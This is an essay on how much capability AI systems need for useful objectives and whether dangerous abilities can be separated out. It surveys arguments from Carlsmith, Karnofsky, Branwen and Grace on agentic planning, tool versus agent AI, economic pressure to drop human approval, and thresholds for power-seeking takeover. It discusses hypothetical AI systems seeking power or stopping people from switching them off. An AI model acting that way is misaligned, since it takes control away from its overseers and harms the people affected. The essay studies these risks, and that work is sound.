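# How Much Capability AI Systems Need to Pursue Objectives People Care About, and Whether It Can Be Divided by Task

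## What capability, tasks, domains and objectives mean here

In AI research, a system's capability is what it can do. Systems differ in how well they do things and in how many things they do. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player, in all three games of a match in May 2017. AlphaGo cannot represent anything off the board. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, a model it began to release in September 2026, writes software, operates a computer and handles scientific and general professional work, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. OpenAI's demonstration video shows the model ordering food while it codes a game.

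One argument about AI risk starts from systems like GPT-6 Astra. Many outcomes that people want, such as profitable firms, new medicines and military advantage, seem to require systems that can plan, understand the world and act in it, and a system with those abilities might also be able to cause harm on a very large scale. The reply is that a system can excel at one task without becoming good at others. AlphaGo got better at Go without getting better at politics, so perhaps developers could build in the useful abilities and leave out the dangerous ones. Part of this dispute is about evidence, but a fair amount of it comes from people using "capability" to mean several different things.

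### Tasks, domains and profiles

A task is a piece of work with a criterion of success, such as proving a theorem or winning a game of Go. A domain is a group of tasks that draw on related knowledge and skill, such as software, biology or persuasion. The borders between domains are partly a matter of convenience. (Writing a fraudulent email that gets someone to install a program could sit under software or under persuasion.)

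A narrow system performs well in one domain and has little or no ability outside it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is an extreme case, with no ability outside its domain. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses these outputs to guide simulated continuations of the game, then picks a move. For Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the input is a stack of seventeen 19-by-19 grids that record the stones and the recent history of play, and a move is the coordinate of a stone. The input cannot represent a person, a power supply or a bank account, and no output would affect one.

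A general-purpose system performs tasks in many domains, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. A recent example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's own scores for it: 69.9% on a test of software engineering, 89.3% on a test of operating a computer and 74.2% on a set of very hard exam questions. The three tests have no common scale, so these scores don't show that the model is better at operating a computer than at software engineering.

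A capability profile lists a system's level of ability in each domain, and it needs scales that allow comparison. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates both systems and tasks on the same 18 scales, where 0 means that a task makes no demand of that kind. In its example with four abilities, a system with the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) is given a task that demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but it is predicted to fail because the task needs 4 of the second and the system has only 2. The simple rule is that a system with abilities $a_i$ succeeds at a task with demands $d_i$ when $a_i \geq d_i$ for every $i$.

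The rule is too strict to describe real work, because a surplus in one ability can sometimes make up for a shortage in another. For example, someone who can't persuade an employee to reveal a password may be able to break in without it. Zhou and colleagues get better predictions from a statistical model trained on the demand levels than from comparing two profiles by eye. Still, the rule is good enough for stating the question.

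What a profile should record is what the system can do when it is well prompted, equipped and motivated. The condition is there because a poor result has more than one explanation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, meaning possession of a capability, from performance, meaning its successful display. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a formal version. A model $M$ has a capability if its average score $m$, over a spread of questions $q$ and prompts $p$, stays well above a baseline $\tau$:

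$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\left[m(M; q, p)\right] \geq \tau$$

The model must still succeed when the wording changes slightly, so succeeding once by luck or on only one phrasing doesn't count. The same paper distinguishes latent capabilities, which better prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which would take further training. A latent capability belongs on the profile even if today's users never see it, because anyone who later finds the right prompt can use it.

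### Level, breadth, learning and propensity

"More capable" can mean better at a given task or able to do more tasks. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind built their "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) framework on this distinction. They define performance as "the depth of an AI system's capabilities", measured against humans on a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the target levels, which run from the 50th percentile of skilled adults ("competent") through the 90th and 99th to better than every human. It lists AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

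On this definition, a system's breadth depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. A model might reach the 50th percentile across most office work but the 99th only in programming, which makes it broad by the first standard and narrow by the second. Breadth also comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as either-or, and they propose five grades of it. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" class between narrow and general for systems that cover several domains. These intermediate cases matter here because a system with some domains deliberately left out would be one of them.

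A system's level of capability can also vary within a single game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program running at superhuman strength. The opponents didn't play Go well, but they lured KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts could learn to beat superhuman programs the same way, unaided. So the claim that such programs beat every human holds when people play in the normal way, and a single figure for a domain can hide a serious weakness.

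People can also confuse the ability to learn a task with the ability to perform it. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, one of the most detailed versions of the risk argument, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) complains that the usual contrast between "AGI" and "narrow AI" too easily mixes up the two. Eric Drexler (2018) draws the same distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He points out that we call a child intelligent because the child can learn, but we call a senior expert intelligent because the expert can solve hard problems, and we would still do so if the expert never learned anything again.

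People find it hard to separate skill at a task from a general ability to learn because the two go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using a general ability that would also have served for many other things. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill doesn't imply this ability in machines, because with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task even if it has no general ability to learn.

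AlphaZero's learning algorithm works for three games, but each finished program plays only one, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. Starting from only the rules, and with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games, the algorithm overtook a leading chess program within four hours of training, a leading program for shogi (Japanese chess) within two, and the version of AlphaGo known as AlphaGo Lee within eight. Whether AlphaZero is "general" therefore depends on whether the word refers to the learning algorithm or the finished program. The DeepMind framework arguably blurs this distinction, because it counts learning new skills among the tasks that a general system performs.

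The scores in a capability profile therefore need a date and a description of the system's opportunities to learn. A system that scores low in biology but is good at learning new subjects may soon score higher if it has access to textbooks and permission to keep learning. A frozen system with the same score will not improve until someone retrains it.

Then there is what a system tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the difference plainly: capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Their 28 propensities include risk aversion, cooperativeness and the need for power, none of which is an ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show that the two also behave differently in the mathematics. A standard model from the testing of humans gives the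 chance of success at a task as

$$P = \sigma\left(a(\theta - b)\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ a number for how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At $\theta = b$ the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

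$$P = A\,\sigma\left(a(\theta - b_l)\right)\,\sigma\left(a(b_u - \theta)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. Someone with too little risk aversion takes the $500 gamble and someone with too much takes the sure $10, so both miss the best option, the $30 gamble. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, no amount of the tendency is too much, and the formula becomes the one for ability.

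Confusing capability with propensity leads to errors in both directions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. A tester who saw only the score might conclude that the system couldn't persuade. Conversely, a capability profile high enough for large-scale harm doesn't show that the system would cause any. The system must also tend toward harm, or a person must direct it to cause harm.

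### From tasks to objectives

A human-relevant objective is an outcome in the world that people want and would pay or compete for, rather than a score on a test. Suppose a company wants to raise its revenue by 10% within a year. It has to analyze its sales records to find out why customers leave, build the feature that departing customers kept asking for, and persuade its biggest clients to renew in the meantime. It also has to set prices based on a guess at how rivals will respond, and should probably have a lawyer review the new contract. Someone has to decide which of these tasks comes first and what to do if the feature is late. Every sub-task can succeed by its own standard (the code passes its tests, the contract is sound) while revenue falls.

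Carlsmith gives a similar list for objectives of this kind, including gathering information, dealing with stakeholders and allocating resources. He argues that such work benefits from what he calls agentic planning and strategic awareness. Roughly, agentic planning means acting on plans based on a model of the world, and strategic awareness means that the model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power.

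The sub-tasks can be divided among several models. In Carlsmith's toy example of an automated chief executive, one system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into jobs for further systems. The combined system pursues earnings, although none of the four does so on its own. People could also do some of this work. A profile can therefore describe a single model or a whole arrangement of models, tools and staff, and anyone who claims that a capability is missing has to specify which of these lacks it.

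### Two profiles

The dispute is about how the capability profile a given objective requires compares with the profile large-scale harm would require. Large-scale harm means mass casualties, damage in the trillions of dollars, or humans losing control of their future. Capability can usefully be divided for an objective if and only if some systems able to reach that objective lack the profile for large-scale harm.

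The levels below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the harm in question is trillion-dollar damage through cyber-attacks.

| Domain | Raise one company's revenue by a tenth | Take over a contested world market | Cause the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Biology | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy | 2 | 4 | 4 |

A system with exactly the levels in the revenue column can do its job but can't cause the harm, because it falls one level short in software and two in strategy. For the world market, any system that meets the second column also meets the third, so the only ways left to limit the danger are to influence what the system tends to do or to restrict what it can reach.

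There is usually more than one route to harm, and a system has to fall short of the capability each one requires. Suppose that causing mass casualties with an engineered pathogen would require (1, 1, 5, 2), in the order of the table, and that designing vaccines for new diseases requires (2, 1, 5, 2). A vaccine system at those levels falls far short of the cyber-attack profile but meets or exceeds every level in the pathogen profile.

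A gap between two columns is also only a difference in what the objectives require. Developers don't set each level separately; they train a model and find out what it can do. If training that raises software and persuasion to 3 also reliably raises software and strategy to 4, then that training alone can't produce the harmless revenue system, even though its objective doesn't require the extra ability. Developers would have to remove the surplus afterwards or keep people from using it. Whether abilities do rise together in this way depends on how models acquire them, which an invented table can't show.

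## Why objectives people care about reward capable, planning systems

Developers mostly build what somebody wants to use or buy, so one way to guess which abilities AI systems will have is to ask what people would pay for. Carlsmith takes this approach, assuming that companies and governments will want to automate research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and strategy because being very good at these things brings power. He asks whether the systems that do this work will make plans and understand how power works, or whether an automated economy could run on systems that do neither. He sees several pressures toward building planners, though he admits that they could turn out to be unimportant.

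### What counts as planning

Carlsmith illustrates agentic planning with a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes (this flight lands on Tuesday, that one on Wednesday) to choose actions whose outcomes score well by some criterion. A system counts as an agentic planner if it does something close enough to this that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans the same way.

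A system counts as planning if it chooses its outputs by modelling what they would lead to. Its objective doesn't have to be long-term, and it doesn't have to learn anything new or maximise anything consistently. AlphaGo and AlphaZero qualify because they choose moves by looking ahead in a model of the game. A system that only answers questions can qualify too. A thermostat doesn't, because it reacts to the temperature without modelling what its actions lead to. A language model that writes an excellent business plan may not qualify either. If it produced the plan only because that kind of text was likely to come next, it didn't choose its output to bring anything about.

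Strategic awareness requires a good deal more. The system's model of the world has to be broad and accurate enough to predict, about as well as humans can, what would happen if it gained more computing power or stopped people from switching it off, and the system has to use those predictions when it plans. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it models only the game of Go. Carlsmith doubts that self-driving cars qualify either, since as he understands them they combine a road map with short-range predictions about traffic. Planning and strategic awareness both come in degrees, and an objective can reward planning without rewarding much strategic awareness.

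### Usefulness, cheap methods and by-products

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting AI systems to plan is that planning is useful, especially where nobody can learn by trial and error. A company can't launch the same product a million times to see which launch works, the way a chess program can play a million practice games. Anyone who gets only one attempt has to work out beforehand what each option would lead to. Carlsmith thinks this is true of selling products, running experiments and pursuing political or military goals, and of many of the smaller jobs inside them. Planning may even help a system that only makes predictions, because such a system has to decide which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow.

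Strategic awareness is useful because other people affect whether a plan works. A system that plans a price war has to predict what the rival will do, what a regulator would block and what a larger market share would make possible. It's hard to see how a developer could give a system that knowledge without also teaching it that money, allies and access help with almost any plan.

The value of extra ability depends on the task. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that some tasks have little room for improvement. No machine will beat the best humans at tic-tac-toe, and forks are already nearly as good as they can be. But she expects plenty of room in competitive tasks, where the value of a performance depends on how good the opponent is. A firm that had an excellent sales strategy last year may need a better one this year because its rivals have improved.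 Many of the objectives in Carlsmith's argument are competitive in this way, so no level of ability is obviously enough.

Carlsmith's second reason is that developers may end up making planners because that is the cheapest way to make something useful, even if no single task requires a planner. Similarly, if the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay as much or more for tables that resist fire. Most valuable tasks probably don't come with much training data, so building a separate system for each could be slow and expensive. It might be easier to train one system with a broad picture of the world, which can pick up new tasks from a few examples, and then adjust it for each job. Developers often give a system this broad picture by training it on huge amounts of internet text, which Carlsmith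 notes is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation.

Planning could also appear without anyone intending it. A system trained only to predict text might develop a process that makes and carries out plans if this improved its predictions, and its developers might not be able to tell. A system might also work out something strategically important from data that looked harmless. Several modules that nobody designed as an agent might behave like one when connected.

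These reasons aren't independent. As Carlsmith says, planning is more likely to arise as a by-product if it is useful, since training tends to keep whatever improves performance. If planning didn't help predict text, we would have little reason to expect a text predictor to plan. The point about cheap methods is more independent. It would hold even if no single valuable task needed a planner, provided that the cheapest way to cover many tasks still involved one. Carlsmith nevertheless puts the most weight on usefulness. He says he would be substantially comforted to learn that planning systems had no special advantage at the tasks people want done.

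### A poor record of prediction

Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt his case. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, at least at the performance levels he knew in 2021. Specialisation has benefits, and specialised systems may need less understanding of the wider world. If planning systems are dangerous, customers also have a reason to prefer something else.

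His most interesting doubt concerns a whole style of argument. People often reason that humans use some ability to do a task, so an AI system that does the task will need the same ability. Carlsmith's impression is that such claims have a poor track record. One might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, yet the self-driving cars of his day had little of it. One might have expected complex code or StarCraft, a strategy video game, to require high-level planning, but he couldn't tell whether the systems that wrote code and played StarCraft were planning or not. (Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, and it would be rash to conclude that they have thought about the winter.)

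These failed predictions about what tasks require should lower anyone's confidence that running a company requires strategic awareness. I don't think they should eliminate that confidence, because systems can get more practice at some tasks than others. StarCraft programs can play enormous numbers of games and self-driving cars can record a great many miles, so they can learn to react well to most situations they will meet. Someone who expects the same for a takeover bid or a new kind of war has to explain where the practice would come from. The failed predictions also aren't evidence about what the resulting systems contain, since a program may write good code without our knowing whether it plans.

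Dividing the work among specialised systems, as Drexler proposes, doesn't necessarily avoid planning either. In Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive, none of the modules plans on its own, but the combined system does. He thinks the work people want done is full of "strategically-aware agentic planning shaped holes", and that leaving them empty would make AI much less useful. People could do some of this planning themselves.

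### AI as a tool

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed something like this in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on AI risk. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the argument. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can take the route, change the settings or ignore the advice, and nothing in the program would lead it to deceive anyone.

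Karnofsky says a tool and an agent differ by one instruction. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data, but the tool then displays the result, while the agent carries out the action. He says that in almost all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action and leave out the action. He expected very general AI to work this way by default, and thought such a tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

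He answered some obvious objections. A tool that needs more data can recommend what to collect, and people can let it skip particular reviews once experience shows those steps are safe. If some programmers would build agents anyway to gain power quickly, he thought the right response was to stop them from launching unsafe agents, since people that reckless would be unlikely to use a theory of safe ones. This is a reasonable answer to the Singularity Institute, but it doesn't remove the incentive to build agents.

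In Karnofsky's scheme, the tool and the agent have the same capabilities, because both must find the best action. A tool that recommends how to raise a company's revenue needs the same understanding of customers, rivals and regulators as an agent that raises it. The proposal makes the tool safer by withholding the means to act, but anyone who controls the code can add them by changing the last instruction. Google Maps is harmless mostly because its model covers little beyond roads and traffic. The safety of a tool with a much broader model would depend far more on the person who reads its advice.

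### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern Branwen (2018), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two replies to Karnofsky. One is economic: agents act better than tools do, partly because they don't have to wait for people. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a share $p$ of the original time goes to the part that improves, and that part becomes $s$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

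$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If an AI system does eight hours of a ten-hour job and a person spends the other two checking and approving the result, then $p = 0.8$. However large the speedup $s$ on the AI system's part becomes, the overall speedup $S$ can't exceed $1/0.2 = 5$, because the two hours of checking and approval remain.

| Speed-up of the AI system's part | Hours with approval | Overall speed-up | Hours without approval | Further gain from dropping approval |
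|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1.25 times |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7 | 4 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 times |
| 100 | 2.08 | 4.8 | 0.08 | 26 times |

The last column matters most for incentives. A firm that drops the approval step finishes 1.25 times as fast with the original system, and 26 times as fast with a system a hundred times as fast. So a company can have good reasons to keep people in the process today and strong reasons to remove them later, even if no one's attitude to risk changes.

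Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of decisions. Trading firms therefore can't involve many people in each decision, and when something goes wrong, staff may struggle to intervene before losses mount. People can also add errors. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, Branwen says the human contribution shrank until, around 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misclicks.

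The formula helps Branwen's case by assuming that approval takes a fixed time and holds up everything else. In practice, ten reviewers can check ten jobs at once, which raises total output even though each job still waits. A firm can also check only a sample of decisions, or give its reviewers better software. Speed also matters less when another step is slow. If a clinical trial takes five years and a committee spends one week approving the design, dropping the committee saves less than half of one percent of the total time.

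Grace makes the related point that AI agents compete with people who have the best available tools, and those tools keep improving. An AI agent that made art would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one with the image generators of late 2022. She grants that agents may keep some advantages, because every part of an agent's work can take the final goal into account, and using one's own ability is smoother than picking up a tool. But she thinks the smoothness matters mainly for brief, fast tasks, since someone making a single large financial decision has time to get out a calculator.

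These points suggest that the pressure to remove people will be uneven. It will probably be strong in trading, defence against cyber-attacks and parts of warfare, where a late answer is often worthless, and much weaker in drug development. That isn't very reassuring, because mistakes in the fast areas can do serious damage and leave little time to correct them.

### Why acting helps a system learn

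Branwen considers his other reply more important. He argues that agents will also be better at the purely intellectual part of the work, because a system that can choose what to examine learns more than one that can only use the data it is given.

A system that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If it receives tests at random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand. If it can choose the temperatures, it can test at 500 degrees, discard the half of the range that the result rules out, and repeat the process on the remaining half. Ten tests are enough, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. In general, for an error of $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the range, choosing the tests reduces the number needed from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to roughly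 $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. Branwen cites a result of this form for a toy problem, but the reduction may be much smaller in real problems.

For some problems, a passive system may never see the examples it needs. Branwen imagines a dataset of random robot-arm movements, which would probably contain no successful grips because a grip takes a long sequence of precise movements. A system that can try things out can gradually improve its best attempt. He also points to AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games and then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

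Branwen offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can decline to act, so it performs as well as a tool where action doesn't help and can do better where it does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. He also concedes that systems with more choices to make are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

But Branwen counts many things as actions, including choosing which part of an image to process, how long to compute and how large a step to take in training. The temperature program chooses its own experiments but has no representation of a company or a government. Grace warns against this kind of shift in meaning, since the goal-directedness that economic pressure favours may be different from the kind that would lead a system to seek control of everything. So Branwen has a good case that systems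 learn better by choosing their data than by receiving it passively, but a much weaker case that learning well requires strategic awareness. The weaker case improves when the system is learning about people. A system that decides which customers to interview and which prices to try, for example, is learning about a market by acting in it.

Developers could let a system learn by acting in a simulation, as AlphaGo learned by playing Go, and then allow it only to give advice after training. This would provide some of the learning benefit without giving the system any power over the world, but the system would still have the planning ability it acquired in training.

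### Weak goals, short goals and trust

Grace's main objection is that buyers may not want systems that pursue goals very consistently. A utility maximiser is the extreme case, since it always does whatever best promotes a fixed measure of value, given its beliefs. For many such measures, it would have reason to control anything that gave it leverage. No physical system can do all the calculation this requires, so she calls every real goal-directed system, humans included, a "pseudo-agent". Weak pseudo-agents make some outcome more likely but act even less like maximisers than humans do.

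Grace illustrates the range with thermostats. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, and a cleverer one might also open the windows. A system far along the scale would buy research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which no thermostat customer wants. Grace argues that if a consistent maximiser would do terrible things when its goal was slightly wrong, then milder versions would do annoying things, and customers would settle for less consistency. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules over staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

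Her example of a weak pseudo-agent is a machine that runs on a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. She thinks such a machine could tidy a house, but says nobody should expect it to find new routes to its goal or work reliably in unfamiliar circumstances. Carlsmith thinks planning is most valuable in those circumstances. Fixed responses might therefore be enough for housework but fail against a competitor who changes tactics every month.

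Grace doubts that a weak pseudo-agent would necessarily become more like a maximiser by noticing and correcting its own inconsistencies, as a defender of the risk argument might claim. She imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She suspects that useless corrections like this are rarer than useful ones, so there is still some pressure toward consistency, though its strength is unknown.

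Carlsmith's incentive argument doesn't depend on systems being maximisers. A system that competently plans a company's purchases, and has no inclination to do anything else, can still be an agentic planner with strategic awareness. Grace's objection gives us reason to think such a system is less likely to seek power on its own, but much less reason to think it couldn't cause harm if someone directed it to.

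Grace makes a similar point about short-term goals. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time saving up for better chess lessons, and a system with short-term goals has little reason to start a long campaign for control. Grace thinks demand for systems with very long-term goals may be limited, because humans often plan years ahead but rarely a century. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year values a million dollars in five years at about $620,000 today, and a million dollars in a century at about $73. Her objection is convincing for goals a century away, but five years is long enough to benefit from raising money, winning allies and weakening rivals, which are ordinary parts of business strategy. If a system could gain power quickly, even a much shorter-term goal might give it a reason to do so.

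Grace points out that an AI system may be a poor employee even if it does excellent work, because nobody can reliably check what its values are or how it will behave. A cautious employer will choose people with ordinary tools where they can do nearly as well. Suppose an agent saves a firm $100,000 a year but carries a 1% annual chance of causing $20 million in damage. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, so a firm that bears all of it should refuse the agent. But if $15 million of the damage would fall on other people, the firm's own expected loss is only $50,000, and it gains by using the agent. Grace acknowledges that buyers will probably choose more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on others.

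Surveys suggest that, for now, distrust limits what companies let agents do. In November 2026 PYMNTS, a business news and research company, published a study of large American companies, 89% of which used agentic AI. Only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently, and 78% would limit them to reading company directories. Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 leaders in 25 countries and found that 10% of organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without human approval, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*. Security, risk management and regulation mattered more to these leaders than cost or speed when they chose AI products. These surveys are good evidence for Grace's view of how buyers behave, but they concern permissions, which a company can change quickly,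 and Karnofsky expected people to drop reviews as they gained experience.

### What firms have deployed, and what they have earned

If planning systems are as useful as Carlsmith supposes, firms should be adopting them and making money from them. The evidence for adoption is stronger than the evidence for profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents from firms with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their firms were scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller firms, the figure stayed at 22%.

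The answer depends heavily on how much use counts as adoption. In a survey by the services company Genpact, 79% of respondents had agents in production but only 20% used them broadly and consistently across functions, as reported in EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026). Chatbots remain more common than agents in the McKinsey survey: 47% of respondents were scaling chatbots across the organisation, against about 20% for agents. (Several of the companies that run these surveys also sell advice on AI, which is a reason for some caution about the enthusiastic numbers.)

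The evidence on profits supports the argument less well. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any of their firm's earnings before interest and tax to AI. The share was 39% in 2025, according to IT Brief Australia, and Tinkoff and colleagues treat it as essentially unchanged. Yet large firms' use of agents rose by almost half over the same period. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its effect significant. Individuals were much more positive, with 80% saying that AI had made them more productive.

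A flat share can be consistent with a strong incentive. If every firm in a market adopts the same software, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, so that nobody's profits rise but any firm that refuses to adopt it falls behind. The share also counts firms that report an effect, regardless of its size. The firms that gained most had redesigned their work around AI, which takes time. These explanations are plausible, but they don't show that today's agents earn much. Most respondents expected their firms to spend more on AI anyway, so for many buyers the incentive seems to come from expected returns.

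Some newer reports are more encouraging. According to a Deloitte report described in *'The progress is real'* (Hale, 2026), some firms are finally seeing a return on their AI investment, though they still lack insight into what works. PYMNTS found that 24% of the companies in the top third of its index of AI use had annual revenue growth above 15%, compared with 12% in the bottom third. PYMNTS warns that this doesn't establish causation, and fast-growing companies may simply have more money to spend on AI.

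So far, firms have shown more demand for systems that get through routine steps than for automated strategists. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, about 15% reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. Use was expanding mainly in low-risk, repeatable work with a quick payback, such as customer support, IT and software development. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes how Adobe, Salesforce and two other companies learned that agents pay off through fewer, more targeted deployments. Grace's weak pseudo-agents would suit much of this routine work.

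McKinsey's survey defined agents as systems built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many jobs, and capable of "autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". A company that uses such an agent to handle refunds may need only a small part of what the underlying model can do. It gets the rest because adapting a general model is often easier than building a refund system from nothing. This is Carlsmith's flammable table, and it suggests that the ease of a development method matters more than he judged in 2021. The models that firms use for routine work may have strategic ability even if there is little demand for strategic planners.

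## How much capability large-scale harm would take

Whether a general model's surplus ability is dangerous depends on how much capability large-scale harm would take. Large-scale harm here mostly means humans permanently losing control of their future. Carlsmith also uses a lower threshold of more than a trillion dollars of damage (in 2021 dollars) by AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He treats these as separate steps because people might still regain control after that much damage.

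### Beating the best humans at something that gives power

Carlsmith says a system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples include research, hacking, persuasion and strategy. AlphaGo doesn't qualify, because being superb at Go doesn't give anyone significant power. The system can consist of many smaller ones, provided that together they can do the tasks almost entirely without people.

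The condition is fairly undemanding because it covers only "some" tasks. A system that hacks better than any human would meet it even if it couldn't write a decent speech. The system wouldn't have to be "human-level AI", which Carlsmith prefers to define as AI that does nearly every job better and more cheaply than human workers. It could fall even further short of superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

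Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold for capability. He wanted to identify systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, so he aimed for a condition closer to necessary for the risk than sufficient. He says some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even collectively. He has never heard a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists. Such a threshold is hard to find partly because the tasks that give power change with society and technology, as when brilliant hacking matters more because power stations are online.

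Large companies illustrate why the condition isn't sufficient. A company can out-engineer and outsell any individual, and Grace points out that much of the usual argument about AI takeover still seems to work if we replace "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations seek power and pursue goals that don't quite match everyone else's. They cause real problems, but people mostly keep those problems under control. Carlsmith had already pointed out that corporations, unlike AI systems, are made of people, so human abilities limit them and human values partly guide them. A company staffed entirely by AI systems would lack both restraints. This difference matters, but it also implies that outperforming the best individual isn't enough by itself.

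The condition isn't necessary for every kind of large-scale harm either. People might cause mass casualties with a narrow design tool that has no strategic ability. A great many systems, each slightly worse than the best humans, might also together gain power that no single system could. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, calls this "supernumerosity" and distinguishes it from "supercapability", which is very high ability at tasks useful for gaining power. The survey adds that people might hand power to AI systems, as when a military lets them control its drones.

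### Where human power comes from

Grace thinks humans dominate other species because of accumulated knowledge and large-scale cooperation. People who explain AI risk often credit human intelligence instead, and infer that something more intelligent would dominate humans. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to what earlier people discovered and passed on, and to things like banks and the internet that help large numbers of people work together. A machine with the intelligence of one human and nothing else would be in Alice's position.

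On this view, a system twice as clever as any human would get a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone else uses, not technology twice as good. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people took several years to build the atomic bomb, even with John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his brilliance, among them. Anyone who expects a slightly superhuman system to invent better weapons on its own is comparing it with one person, when they should compare it with a hundred thousand.

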